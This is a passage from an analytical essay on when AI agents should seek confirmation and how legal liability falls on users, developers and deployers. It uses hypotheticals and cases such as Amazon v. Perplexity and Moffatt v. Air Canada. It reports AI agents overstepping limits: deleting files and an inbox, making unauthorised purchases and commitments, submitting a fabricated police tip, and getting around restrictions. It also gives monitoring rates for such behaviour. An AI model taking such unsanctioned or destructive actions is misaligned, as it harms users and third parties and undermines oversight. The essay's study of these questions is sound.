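To delete Hartley's files without asking, Mara's agent would have to expect to be wrong less than once in 40,000 times. "I want them gone" could not justify that much confidence. An agent buying eggs for Fowler would need to be about 94% sure that he wanted to buy them, if we treat the whole $31.43 as wasted. A request to "find" eggs justifies far less confidence than that.

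Asking can cost more than $2. Heyneman was asleep, so his agent would have had to wait until morning and might have lost the deal. Even if waiting would have cost $500, the agent should have been more than 98% sure before committing him to $31,000. An operator who replies "dont ask me" in effect sets the cost of asking so high that no harm would justify a question.

### What the formula leaves out

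The harm may fall on people other than the user. If *H* includes only the user's losses, deleting the files may look almost harmless, because the $80,000 loss is Hartley's. Adding Hartley's loss to *H* makes the agent ask more often, but Mara might say yes. Once the agent is certain that she wants the deletion, the formula gives an expected harm of zero, even though Hartley still loses the files. The agent needs a separate test for actions it shouldn't take even if the user approves.

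In Anthropic's best-known case from October 2026, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny reports that the testers had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but their instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

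Filling in a form is a reasonable example of what people do on web pages, so the model may have done roughly what the testers asked. Its false tip could have harmed detectives and a grieving family, who had no say in the test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

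*H* also depends on whether the action can be reversed. It might be $100 for a technician's time if Hartley's files have a backup, but it is $80,000 if they don't. The formula also compares only two options, and an agent often has a third. Mara's agent could have moved the files to a hidden folder for 30 days and told her in the morning. That would have put them out of her sight without destroying them, although Hartley might still have complained about losing access.

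The agent's estimate of *p* may also be wrong. If it is right only 80% of the time when it is 95% sure, the expected harm in the $20 case is $4, and it should have asked. Small errors also build up over a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps and the user has an independent 95% chance of approving each one, the chance of the user approving all 20 is about 36%. When an intention is half-formed, *p* can also depend on when and how the agent asks. For example, Mara might approve a deletion at midnight that she would refuse the next morning.

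The formula also assumes that users read the question. If a user catches only a fraction *r* of the unwanted actions and approves the rest by habit, asking prevents only that fraction of the expected harm, so it is worthwhile only when *r*(1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *c*. In the table's $200 case, if the user catches one unwanted action in ten, a question prevents $1 of expected harm and costs $2, so it isn't worth asking. In Mara's case, the question would still be worth asking because it would prevent $400 of expected harm, but the other $3,600 would remain.

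Each unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer and probably also lowers *r* a little. If an agent checks with Mara 50 times a day about email labels, she gets used to clicking yes, and she may click yes to the deletion as well.

An anonymous paper, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, suggests that good personalisation could make this worse. In its example, an investor's trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent's trades feel like her own, so she approves them all and doesn't notice when it starts to take advantage of less informed traders. The theory's predictions still need testing, but it is plausible that people check an agent least when it has usually been right.

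Some users may prefer not to be asked. The same paper cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were more willing to use a machine to get dishonest results when they could give it a high-level goal. A vague instruction can suit someone who wants a result but would rather not know how the agent got it. Such a user deserves more blame than Mara, even if the two users' messages look equally unfinished.

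### Rules that require confirmation

Developers can require an agent to ask before certain kinds of action, whatever the amount, instead of relying on its estimate of *p*. Operator was supposed to get confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. The rule failed when Operator bought Fowler's eggs, and OpenAI told him that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI kept the same approach for ChatGPT's later agent mode, which is meant to ask before making a purchase or sending an email.

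A rule like this wastes some time on cheap purchases, but it protects users when the agent is confident and wrong, as long as the agent follows the rule.

Users can also set the rule themselves, but this doesn't always work. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her email. She had tried it on a small dummy inbox first. According to *AI agents behaving badly*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, her real inbox was so big that the agent lost the instruction. She had to rush to her computer to stop the agent. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which is hard on herself, since she had given the right instruction and tested it.

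Her instruction was only text that the model had to keep track of while it worked. A block in the software around the model is safer because it still applies if the model loses track of what the user said. In The Star's story, Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the agent Heyneman used, recommends something similar. He would let the agent draft any number of emails but prevent it from sending one without checking with the user. If Heyneman's agent had worked that way, he would have woken up to an unsent draft of the acceptance.

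### How often agents overstep

Incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, and Anthropic's October report doesn't give a rate. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts the company reviewed, and the share of test runs in which the behaviour appeared. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, and it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works.

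Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often Claude Mythos Preview, the model that ran commands on the university's server, behaved destructively or got around restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's safety report, gives these figures. In tests of destructive behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, testers supplied the beginning of the model's output. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of the tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Automated monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its individual outputs.

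The two rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The first tests started the model in situations that could lead it into trouble, so their rate is much higher than an ordinary user would see. That rate is more useful for comparing models, and by that measure the newer model improved considerably. The monitoring figure covers a much wider range of work, but it counts only what the monitor caught, and a long task can involve hundreds of completions. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one workaround, if workarounds were spread evenly.

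Neither figure measures how often the model stopped to ask a question, or how often its guess was right when it didn't. A developer would need both numbers to estimate *p*. Researchers could get them by giving an agent instructions with known gaps, recording whether it asked or acted, and then asking the users what they had wanted. They would also need to include some users who hadn't made up their minds, because an agent that is good at guessing budgets that users forgot to mention might still do badly with Mara.

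## When the principal answers for what the agent did

Mara's lawyer could use Tom's best defence, which at first looks even stronger for her. Tom saw his arm push his brother, but Mara wasn't watching when her agent wiped Hartley's files.

### "I didn't do anything"

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Criminal guilt requires a voluntary act.
2. The step that did the harm was the command to delete the files.
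3. Mara neither gave that command nor controlled it.
4. She therefore did nothing the law can punish.

She had no control over the command. She didn't know it was coming, and it may have finished before she could have stopped it. If people shouldn't be liable for what they couldn't prevent, as Husak argues, she doesn't seem to be liable for the command.

The weak point is the assumption that only the delete command counts. Mara also connected the agent to the server, let it delete things there and sent it a message. She did all of this voluntarily, and skipping any one step would have prevented the loss. The Model Penal Code requires only that her conduct "includes" a voluntary act. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains the main offence of damaging data, and it treats causing an act as doing it.

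Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* (2026), a post on a technology law blog, reaches a similar answer using copyright law. In a 1995 California case, a user posted material to a newsgroup, and computers at Netcom, an internet company, copied it automatically. The court asked whose deliberate conduct had started the copying and found that it wasn't Netcom's. The post argues that the link between the user and the result is even closer when the user sends an agent to pursue a goal. The comparison is only partly fair to Mara, because she never chose the deletion, whereas the newsgroup user chose what to post.

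The reply therefore establishes a voluntary act in nearly every case, but that doesn't prove much, since buying a kitchen knife is a voluntary act too. Mara's guilt then depends on what she had in mind when she pressed send and whether her message caused the damage. The defence is more useful to the owner whose household agent overheard a complaint about a coworker and posted lies. That owner's last relevant act may have been setting up the agent, years before there was anything to complain about.

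Judges usually treat another adult's free and informed choice as breaking the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a syringe of heroin had not caused the death of the man who chose to inject it. An AI agent also selects among options, but the law treats it as a thing, so its selection shouldn't break the chain. Mara could still argue that the result was too far-fetched. The Model Penal Code excludes results that are "too remote or accidental", which would probably cover an agent that responded to her message by phoning in a bomb threat. Deleting the supplier's files is much less remote when the agent has access to them and she has just told it she wants the supplier gone.

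*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) also focuses on intent. In its example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent organises an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to run it. Krook counts the prompt as the user's act but clears the user because they never intended a crime. That is right for offences that require intent. If the user had already watched the agent break rules to make money, though, a prosecutor could allege recklessness, which is enough for some offences. Krook would change the law to make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability would convict careful users along with careless ones, so it seems better suited to compensation than to punishment.

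### Authority, and approval after the event

Civil courts have long held people responsible for choices others made on their behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is the main summary of the rules in the United States, and English law has similar rules.

Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, plus the implied authority to fill gaps in those instructions. Ending a supply contract doesn't normally require deleting the supplier's files, so a human assistant who deleted them would probably have exceeded his authority. In Riedl and Desai's example, an assistant who is allowed $100 for postage but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Software has no money, so someone else has to pay the $50.

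Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that an agent has authority. The deal can bind the principal even if the agent broke its instructions. If Heyneman's agent wrote to the Swiss businessman from Heyneman's usual email account, the businessman could argue that Heyneman had presented those messages as his own. That argument would be weaker if the emails were labeled as written by software, because the businessman would have had a reason to check before relying on a promise of 24,000 francs.

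A principal can also ratify an act by approving it after learning the important facts, or by knowingly keeping its benefits. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. This suits half-formed intentions well, because the principal can finish making up her mind after the act. If Mara discovered the deletion at breakfast and replied "good, leave it", Hartley's lawyers would cite her reply as ratification. Her approval couldn't make her guilty of a crime, since guilt depends on her state of mind at the time of the act, but people might still think worse of her for being pleased.

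An employer answers for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, but not for those he commits while pursuing purposes of his own. Courts call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way for coffee is on a detour. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend and hits a cyclist there, he is on a frolic, and his employer is probably not liable.

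### Why software is not an agent in law

The obvious objection is that none of this law was written for machines. The definition Riedl and Desai quote from the *Restatement* requires both sides to consent to the agent acting for the principal and under the principal's control. A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and risks a lawsuit, or even prison, for misbehaving. Mara's software never agreed to anything and faces no such penalties. The *Restatement*'s commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

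English law has the same difficulty. In its July 2026 statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found vicarious liability (liability for another's wrong) hard to apply directly to AI systems, according to Solicitors Journal. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI at work. If Mara wrote her message while working for a company, Hartley could therefore sue the company for her carelessness without having to treat the software as an employee.

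The objection is sound, but it helps Mara less than her lawyer might hope. An employer isn't liable for a driver's frolic because the driver is a separate person pursuing his own ends. If Mara's agent is only an instrument, it can't go on a frolic, and she has to defend how she used it. In California, the statute AB 316 also stops a defendant who used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence.

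### Crimes through other people

Criminal law holds people responsible for crimes they commit through innocent agents. In *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case that Krook recounts, a husband poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who passed it to their child. The child died. The wife was an innocent agent because she didn't know about the poison, so the court convicted only the husband of murder.

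A prosecutor wouldn't need this rule for Mara's software, which is more like the apple than the wife. The rule could matter if the software hired a person, as agents on some online platforms already can. Suppose Mara wanted the files destroyed, and her agent paid an unsuspecting freelancer to wipe the folder. A court could treat the freelancer's act as Mara's. The rule still requires a guilty mind, which the husband had because he meant to kill somebody, but which Mara would lack if she were undecided about destroying the files.

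Solicitation, the offence of asking someone to commit a crime, fits even less well. The Model Penal Code requires a request to "another person", made with the purpose of getting the crime committed, so an instruction to software doesn't count. Henry II did have people listening to him, but under the Code a prosecutor would have to prove that he spoke in order to have Becket killed, and his angry words alone wouldn't prove it.

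Krook suggests that in English law, a user who gives an agent a criminal goal is also responsible if the agent commits a larger crime of the same kind that the user foresaw as a possibility. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intention. By analogy, a user who sends an agent to copy one secret file, knowing it might wipe the whole server, doesn't automatically intend the wiping, though he may well be reckless about it.

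### Sorting the cases by who planned what

Yao tries to keep the useful parts of agency law in US tort cases without treating software as a person. He divides interactions into pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and compares each with a situation courts already know. Joint planning comes in two forms, depending on who sets the goal.

| Interaction | Who planned the harmful step | Comparison | Effect on the user |
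|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user, who directs every step | An ordinary product | Ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply |
| Joint planning, user's goal | The agent, as a way to reach the user's goal | An independent contractor | Generally not liable for methods the user neither controlled nor knowingly approved |
| Joint planning, AI's advice | The AI recommends it and the user carries it out | A professional relying on a consultant | Shares the fault if the user skipped checks that the system made possible |
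| Autonomous drift | The agent, toward an aim the user never set | An employee on a frolic | Not liable for the agent's conduct |

To classify a case, a court would look at the step that caused the harm and use the log to answer four questions. Did the user set a goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Did the agent have permission for the step? Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected someone else, and taken without confirmation? If the user set a goal and a chain connects it to the step, the case is joint planning, however bad the method. A high-risk step triggers a duty to ask the user but doesn't change the category.

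On these tests, Heyneman's sponsorship counts as joint planning because it was a way of getting into Davos, even if an unauthorised one. Yao thinks a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment, and that Heyneman should bear part of the fault only if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make deals or payments.

Mara's case shows a weakness in the scheme. If she had decided to drop Hartley, she set a goal and the agent treated the deletion as a way to reach it, which is joint planning. If she was only venting, there was no goal, and the deletion looks more like drift. The log contains the same message in both cases, so a court would probably have to go by what her words reasonably meant.

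The contractor comparison may also be too lenient toward users. It is fair not to hold a homeowner liable for a roofer's methods partly because the roofer, unlike software, is a separate business that knows the work and can be sued if it goes wrong. Even with human contractors, American courts make exceptions for careless hiring and especially dangerous work. Mara could escape liability for the agent's choice of method and still be liable for being careless about what she let it access.

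### Contracts that nobody read

In contract law, a deal that no human considered can still bind a principal. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

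These laws remove the objection that a contract needs a human decision at the moment of agreement. They don't settle whether Heyneman's agent had authority to promise the money, so the businessman would still have to rely on some form of authority if US law governed the deal. The uniform act lets people escape certain mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. This rule probably wouldn't help Fowler, the columnist whose agent bought the eggs, because it protects an individual who, say, types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, and the mistake in his case was his own agent's.

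*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore Court of Appeal decision, shows how judges look for a state of mind when programs trade with each other. A system failure at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led to trades with the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. As Solicitors Journal explains, the majority looked at what the programmer of the trading software had in mind when he wrote it. He hadn't known that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake, so the defence failed and Quoine was in breach for cancelling the trades.

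That answer works for software that follows fixed rules, because the programmer chose the rules, but it works badly for an agent built on a language model. Nobody at the company that trained the model had a view about a sponsorship in Davos, and Heyneman was thinking about a speaking slot. A court could instead ask what Heyneman knew when he gave the instruction, or whether the businessman realised something had gone wrong. The second question seems fairer to both sides, since contract law already protects people who reasonably rely on what they are told.

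### Whose visit was it?

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, became the first appeals court to apply the federal hacking statute to an AI agent. It had to decide whether the user or the company behind the agent was visiting a website.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon. According to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

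According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. It relied on section 1030, better known as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and on a Californian law much like it. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the judge's view, customers could let the Assistant into their accounts, but that didn't amount to permission from Amazon.

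The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers, and the judges thought it probably couldn't. Only the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did. Perplexity hadn't gained access through the Assistant either, because the court found that the user, with the Assistant's help, is the one "who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The Assistant itself couldn't be the one gaining access, since the statute applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. EFF, a digital rights group whose brief the court praised, points out that this made questions about the AI's own "intent"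 irrelevant.

The Californian claim failed for the same reason. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the state's statute may define access more broadly but still applies to a person who causes the access.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. But they limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts of the case. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", they wrote, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

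The result depended heavily on where the software ran. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its service caused messages to be sent through Facebook, and assumed that the company itself had gained access. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might still reach the same result if an agent contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. Two shoppers could therefore type the same request into similar-looking agents, and the law might attribute one visit to the shopper and the other to the agent's developer.

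Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August. In its petition, it complained that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continued in the district court. In an amended complaint of 21 September, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice telling shoppers that using an unauthorised agent breaks the conditions they agreed to.

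The ruling was a victory for Perplexity, but it left the company's customers more exposed to legal claims. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users. A contract claim would be the easiest, since Amazon wouldn't have to prove that a shopper intended to break its terms, or had even read them. A criminal case would be much harder, because it would require proof that the shopper accessed Amazon's systems intentionally and without authorisation.

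The court also uses "tool" much more broadly than Yao, who keeps the word for software that the user directs step by step. He would class a shopper who asks an agent to find a kettle and leaves the rest to it under joint planning. Both views can be right, because the court was deciding who had entered a computer and Yao is asking who should pay for a harmful method.

### Fault in handing over the job

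Treating the agent's act as the user's doesn't show that she was at fault. The four questions from the cases on prior fault help determine whether she was. They apply about as well to delegating a task as to driving while drowsy, and they show several ways a user can be at fault.

Mara might give the agent more access than the job needs. An agent that reads her invoices doesn't need permission to delete another company's files, and she could have removed that permission in a few minutes. If the software offered only full access or none, it would be harder to blame her.

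If the user turns off confirmations, Yao would treat that as a new decision by her, which can increase her share of the fault if she understood what she was giving up. It might also give a developer she sued for her own losses the defence that she had accepted the risk. That defence wouldn't help anyone against Hartley, who hadn't accepted any risk. It also matters whether she turned off every check on the first day or gave up after the fiftieth question about email labels.

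A user is more to blame if she ignores earlier overreach. The first time an agent deletes something on a vague order, she may just be unlucky. If she keeps giving it vague orders and the same permissions, she does so knowing the danger, and a prosecutor could compare her to Decina, who drove knowing that he might have a seizure. The operator who kept telling a coding agent not to ask questions would be in a similar position if the agent had attacked people before, but there is no sign that it had.

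A principal might also be vague on purpose, like a manager who tells an agent to "sort out" a competitor and then never opens its reports. American courts can treat this as wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court said the basic requirements are that the person believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mara doesn't meet that test, since her message was vague because she hadn't worked out what she wanted, not because she was avoiding anything.

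### What people do when they can leave it to the machine

Experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 show how much a vague goal can tempt people. The 13 studies had more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so anyone could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

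When people reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a three, about 75% were honest. Among those who only set a goal, using a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, between 12% and 16% were honest. Most of this group turned the dial far enough toward profit that the machine gave false reports, though they never had to tell it to lie.

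The effect is very large, and it appeared whether participants had chosen to delegate or had to. But the stakes were small, and nobody in particular lost money. The dial also isn't much like Mara's message. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers to. But the machines obeyed fully dishonest instructions much more often than the human helpers did, so these requests were more likely to lead to cheating when given to a machine.

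The experiments give courts a reason to take seriously the possibility that a user was vague on purpose, but they can't show that a particular user was. Someone who tells an agent to "maximise profit" may be tacitly inviting it to break the law, or may simply want to make money and assume that it will do so legally.

### Mara's position at each stage

The table uses the same five stages between a passing urge and a settled decision. It assumes that Mara was allowed to use the shared server but had no right to delete Hartley's files, that the agent had never overstepped before, and that she was acting on her own behalf. No court has decided a case like hers. The criminal column covers section 1030 in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in England and Wales. The civil column gives the likely result of a claim based on her own fault, and that result would be broadly similar in both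 places.

| Where Mara stood | Criminal charge | Hartley's claim against her |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing urge** | Not guilty | Probably fails, unless giving the agent such wide access was careless in itself |
| **Wish** | Not guilty | Uncertain, since a careful user might expect an agent to act on "I want" |
| **Goal without chosen means** | Not guilty, unless she saw the risk to the files and English law applies | Probably succeeds if she gave it the power to delete and set no limits |
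| **Conditional plan** | Probably not guilty in the US; possibly guilty in England if she realised it might not wait | Probably succeeds, because she had deletion in mind and left out the condition |
| **Settled decision** | Guilty, if she sent the message to get the files deleted | Succeeds |

English and American law differ over recklessness. The English offence covers a person who knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer and is reckless about damaging its data. The American offence of reckless damage requires unauthorised access, and Mara had permission to be on the server. If courts applied the reasoning of the Perplexity ruling to her agent, its access would count as hers, which would help her against the American charge. Even in England, the prosecution would have to prove that she knew the act was unauthorised, which is difficult if she never settled on the deletion.

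The hardest case is a conditional plan. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a carjacker who was prepared to kill only if the driver resisted still had the intent the offence required. Suppose Mara meant to wipe the folder if Friday's delivery was late. A prosecutor could argue that she, too, had the required intent. But the carjacker had his intent while he was taking the car. Mara didn't send her message in order to have the files wiped that night, so her plan for Friday doesn't supply the intent for a wipe on, say, Wednesday.

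For the same reason, even a settled decision isn't enough. If she had decided to delete the files by hand in the morning and wrote to the agent only to let off steam, she didn't send the message to carry out her decision, though a jury might not believe her.

Whatever Mara's state of mind, Hartley may have trouble winning damages for carelessness. English and American courts are often reluctant to award them when the only loss is financial, and they may disagree about whether wiped files count as damaged property. If Hartley's contract required Mara to look after the files, a contract claim would be simpler and might not depend on fault.

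Earlier warnings would change most of the table. If the agent had wiped another supplier's folder a month before and Mara had left its permissions alone, she might lose the civil case even if she had felt only a passing urge, because she would have known the agent could act on one. In England, a prosecutor could also argue that she was reckless at any of the first four stages.

Moral blame also depends on why she chose her words. Suppose Mara had decided on the deletion and wrote "I want them gone" because it would look innocent in the log. The law would treat her as if she had typed the order outright (the last row of the table), but she would deserve more blame for trying to shift responsibility to the agent.

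## When the developer or deployer answers

Hartley's lawyers might prefer to sue the companies behind Mara's agent, because they are more likely than she is to have $80,000. Tom's brother could also sue whoever designed the arm. Both would have to look at choices that people made months earlier, such as whether the agent asks before deleting anything, or how much evidence the decoder needs before it moves the arm.

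### Carelessness, bad design and missing warnings

In a negligence claim, the injured person argues that a company failed to take reasonable care. American judges often weigh precautions as Judge Learned Hand did in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his test, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The test resembles the formula for when an agent should ask, applied to a whole product instead of a single action.

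Suppose Mara's agent carries out 100,000 bulk deletions a year across all its users. One in 2,000 is unwanted and permanent, and each of these causes an average loss of $10,000, for a total of $500,000 a year. Asking before every deletion would cost users $200,000 in time, at $2 a question. If the questions caught 80% of the mistakes, they would prevent $400,000 of losses. Keeping deleted files for 30 days might cost $50,000 in storage and prevent nearly all the losses, as long as users noticed the mistakes in time. These figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones, and would look careless if it had never tried.

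A design defect claim concerns the product itself. Gervais and Nay quote the American Law Institute's test, under which a design is defective if "the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside product liability, but some have begun to treat it as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims that a chatbot's design had contributed to her son's death. That was an early ruling about a consumer chatbot, and courts would still be reluctant to compensate Hartley for purely financial losses.

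The third kind of claim, failure to warn, succeeds only if a warning would have helped somebody. If the developer tells Tom that his arm may act on an urge, he can keep it away from people he is arguing with, but he can't stop having urges. Yao explains that American courts sometimes hold that a drug company has done enough if it warns the prescribing doctor. By the same reasoning, a leaflet sent to Tom's clinic might defeat Tom's own claim for failure to warn, though his brother would never have seen the leaflet.

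### Safer designs and what they cost

To win a design claim, Tom's brother would need to point to a better arm. Suppose the developer tested three thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Added delay | Commands missed | Unwanted movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 2 in 100 | 6 a month |
| Medium | 0.2 seconds | 5 in 100 | 1 a month |
| High | 0.5 seconds | 15 in 100 | 1 every five months |

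If the developer chose the low threshold, the brother has a good case. The medium threshold would have prevented five out of six unwanted movements, while adding a fifth of a second's delay and three more missed commands in every hundred. He would have more trouble arguing that the developer should have chosen the high threshold, because an arm that misses one command in seven may be little use at dinner.

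The developer could also keep the low threshold and limit how hard the arm can push. Lifting a cup takes much less force than breaking a wrist, and makers of factory robots that work beside people already limit their speed and force. Tom could no longer open a heavy door with the arm, but the limit would protect his brother however badly the decoder misread Tom's intention. Aflalo's team redesigned a decoder to wait for the intended movement, but it is weaker evidence of a safer alternative because they tested it only on recordings.

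The same approach works for Mara's agent. If the agent asked her before permanently deleting another company's files, it would interrupt her perhaps once a month. A way to undo deletions would interrupt her even less. A developer that left out both safeguards would have to explain why.

### California's rule on autonomy

The developer might answer that nobody there chose the deletion, because the agent decided on it alone. California has barred this argument since January 2026, when AB 316 took effect as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition seems to cover Tom's decoder as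 well as Mara's agent.

Defendants can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of another "person or entity". An earlier version of the bill didn't spell this out. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it might exclude any evidence about an AI system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *AB 316* (2025). Under the final text, Mara's developer could argue that she had switched off the confirmations. A jury presumably couldn't assign any of the fault to the agent, because it is neither a person nor an entity.

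A developer that can't argue that the agent acted by itself might still use the foreseeability exception to argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Whether that works depends on how precisely a court describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted that an agent would read "gone" as an order to erase Hartley's folder, but anyone could predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones. The broader description seems fairer because it matches the danger that a confirmation step is there to prevent. But Yao points out that describing the harm broadly doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

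AB 316 may not change the outcome of many cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and claimants still have to prove every element of their claims.

### The airline's chatbot

The committee's example of a company that tried something like this defence is Air Canada. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered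 it to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

The airline also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, but that argument failed too. The tribunal member wrote that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one only partly fits Hartley's claim against the deployer. Air Canada deployed the chatbot and was also the principal it spoke for. Mara's agent acted for Mara, so Air Canada's position is closer to hers than to the deployer's. To win against the deployer, Hartley would need to identify something the deployer did wrong, such as giving the agent permission to delete by default or advertising it as safe to leave unattended. Tom's clinic could similarly be at fault if it lowered the threshold because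 he found the arm slow, without checking what else the arm would then do.

### The new European directive

In the EU, Tom's brother wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, because the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. A substantial software update can count as a new product, so an agent released in 2025 could come under the new rules after an update in 2027.

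The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An AI developer is a manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's product under its own name, as many deployers do. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which for Tom's arm surely includes use by someone in a bad temper. They must also consider the product's ability to keep learning. The recitals (the directive's explanatory introduction) add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a better decoder released later wouldn't by itself prove that Tom's was defective.

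The brother would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, such as its threshold tests. The court can protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the arm was defective.
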